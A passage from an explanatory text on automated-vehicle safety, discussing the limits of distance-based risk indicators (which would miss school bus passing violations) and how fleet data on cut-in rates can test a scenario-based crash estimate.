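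The recordings also come from human drivers. An automated car that reacts faster might safely keep a distance that would be risky for a person, so the Commission's results need checking on automated vehicles before anyone sets a limit. Neither measure would have detected the school bus violations, because a car that pulls out and passes a stationary bus with a clear road ahead has a long distance in front of it and no imminent collision. Only an indicator based on the traffic rule, such as violations per thousand stopped buses, would have detected them.

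A company can also use fleet data to check the assumptions behind a scenario-based risk estimate, long before enough crashes occur to test the estimate directly. The invented estimate for cut-ins in the previous section was based on an assumed rate of 0.002 cut-ins below 15 m per hour of driving. At that rate, a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day should record about 20 of them daily. If it records 60, the predicted number of crashes from close cut-ins triples, from 2 to 6 per million hours. The company would learn this within days and could lower the cars' speed or narrow the ODD while it repeats the tests.
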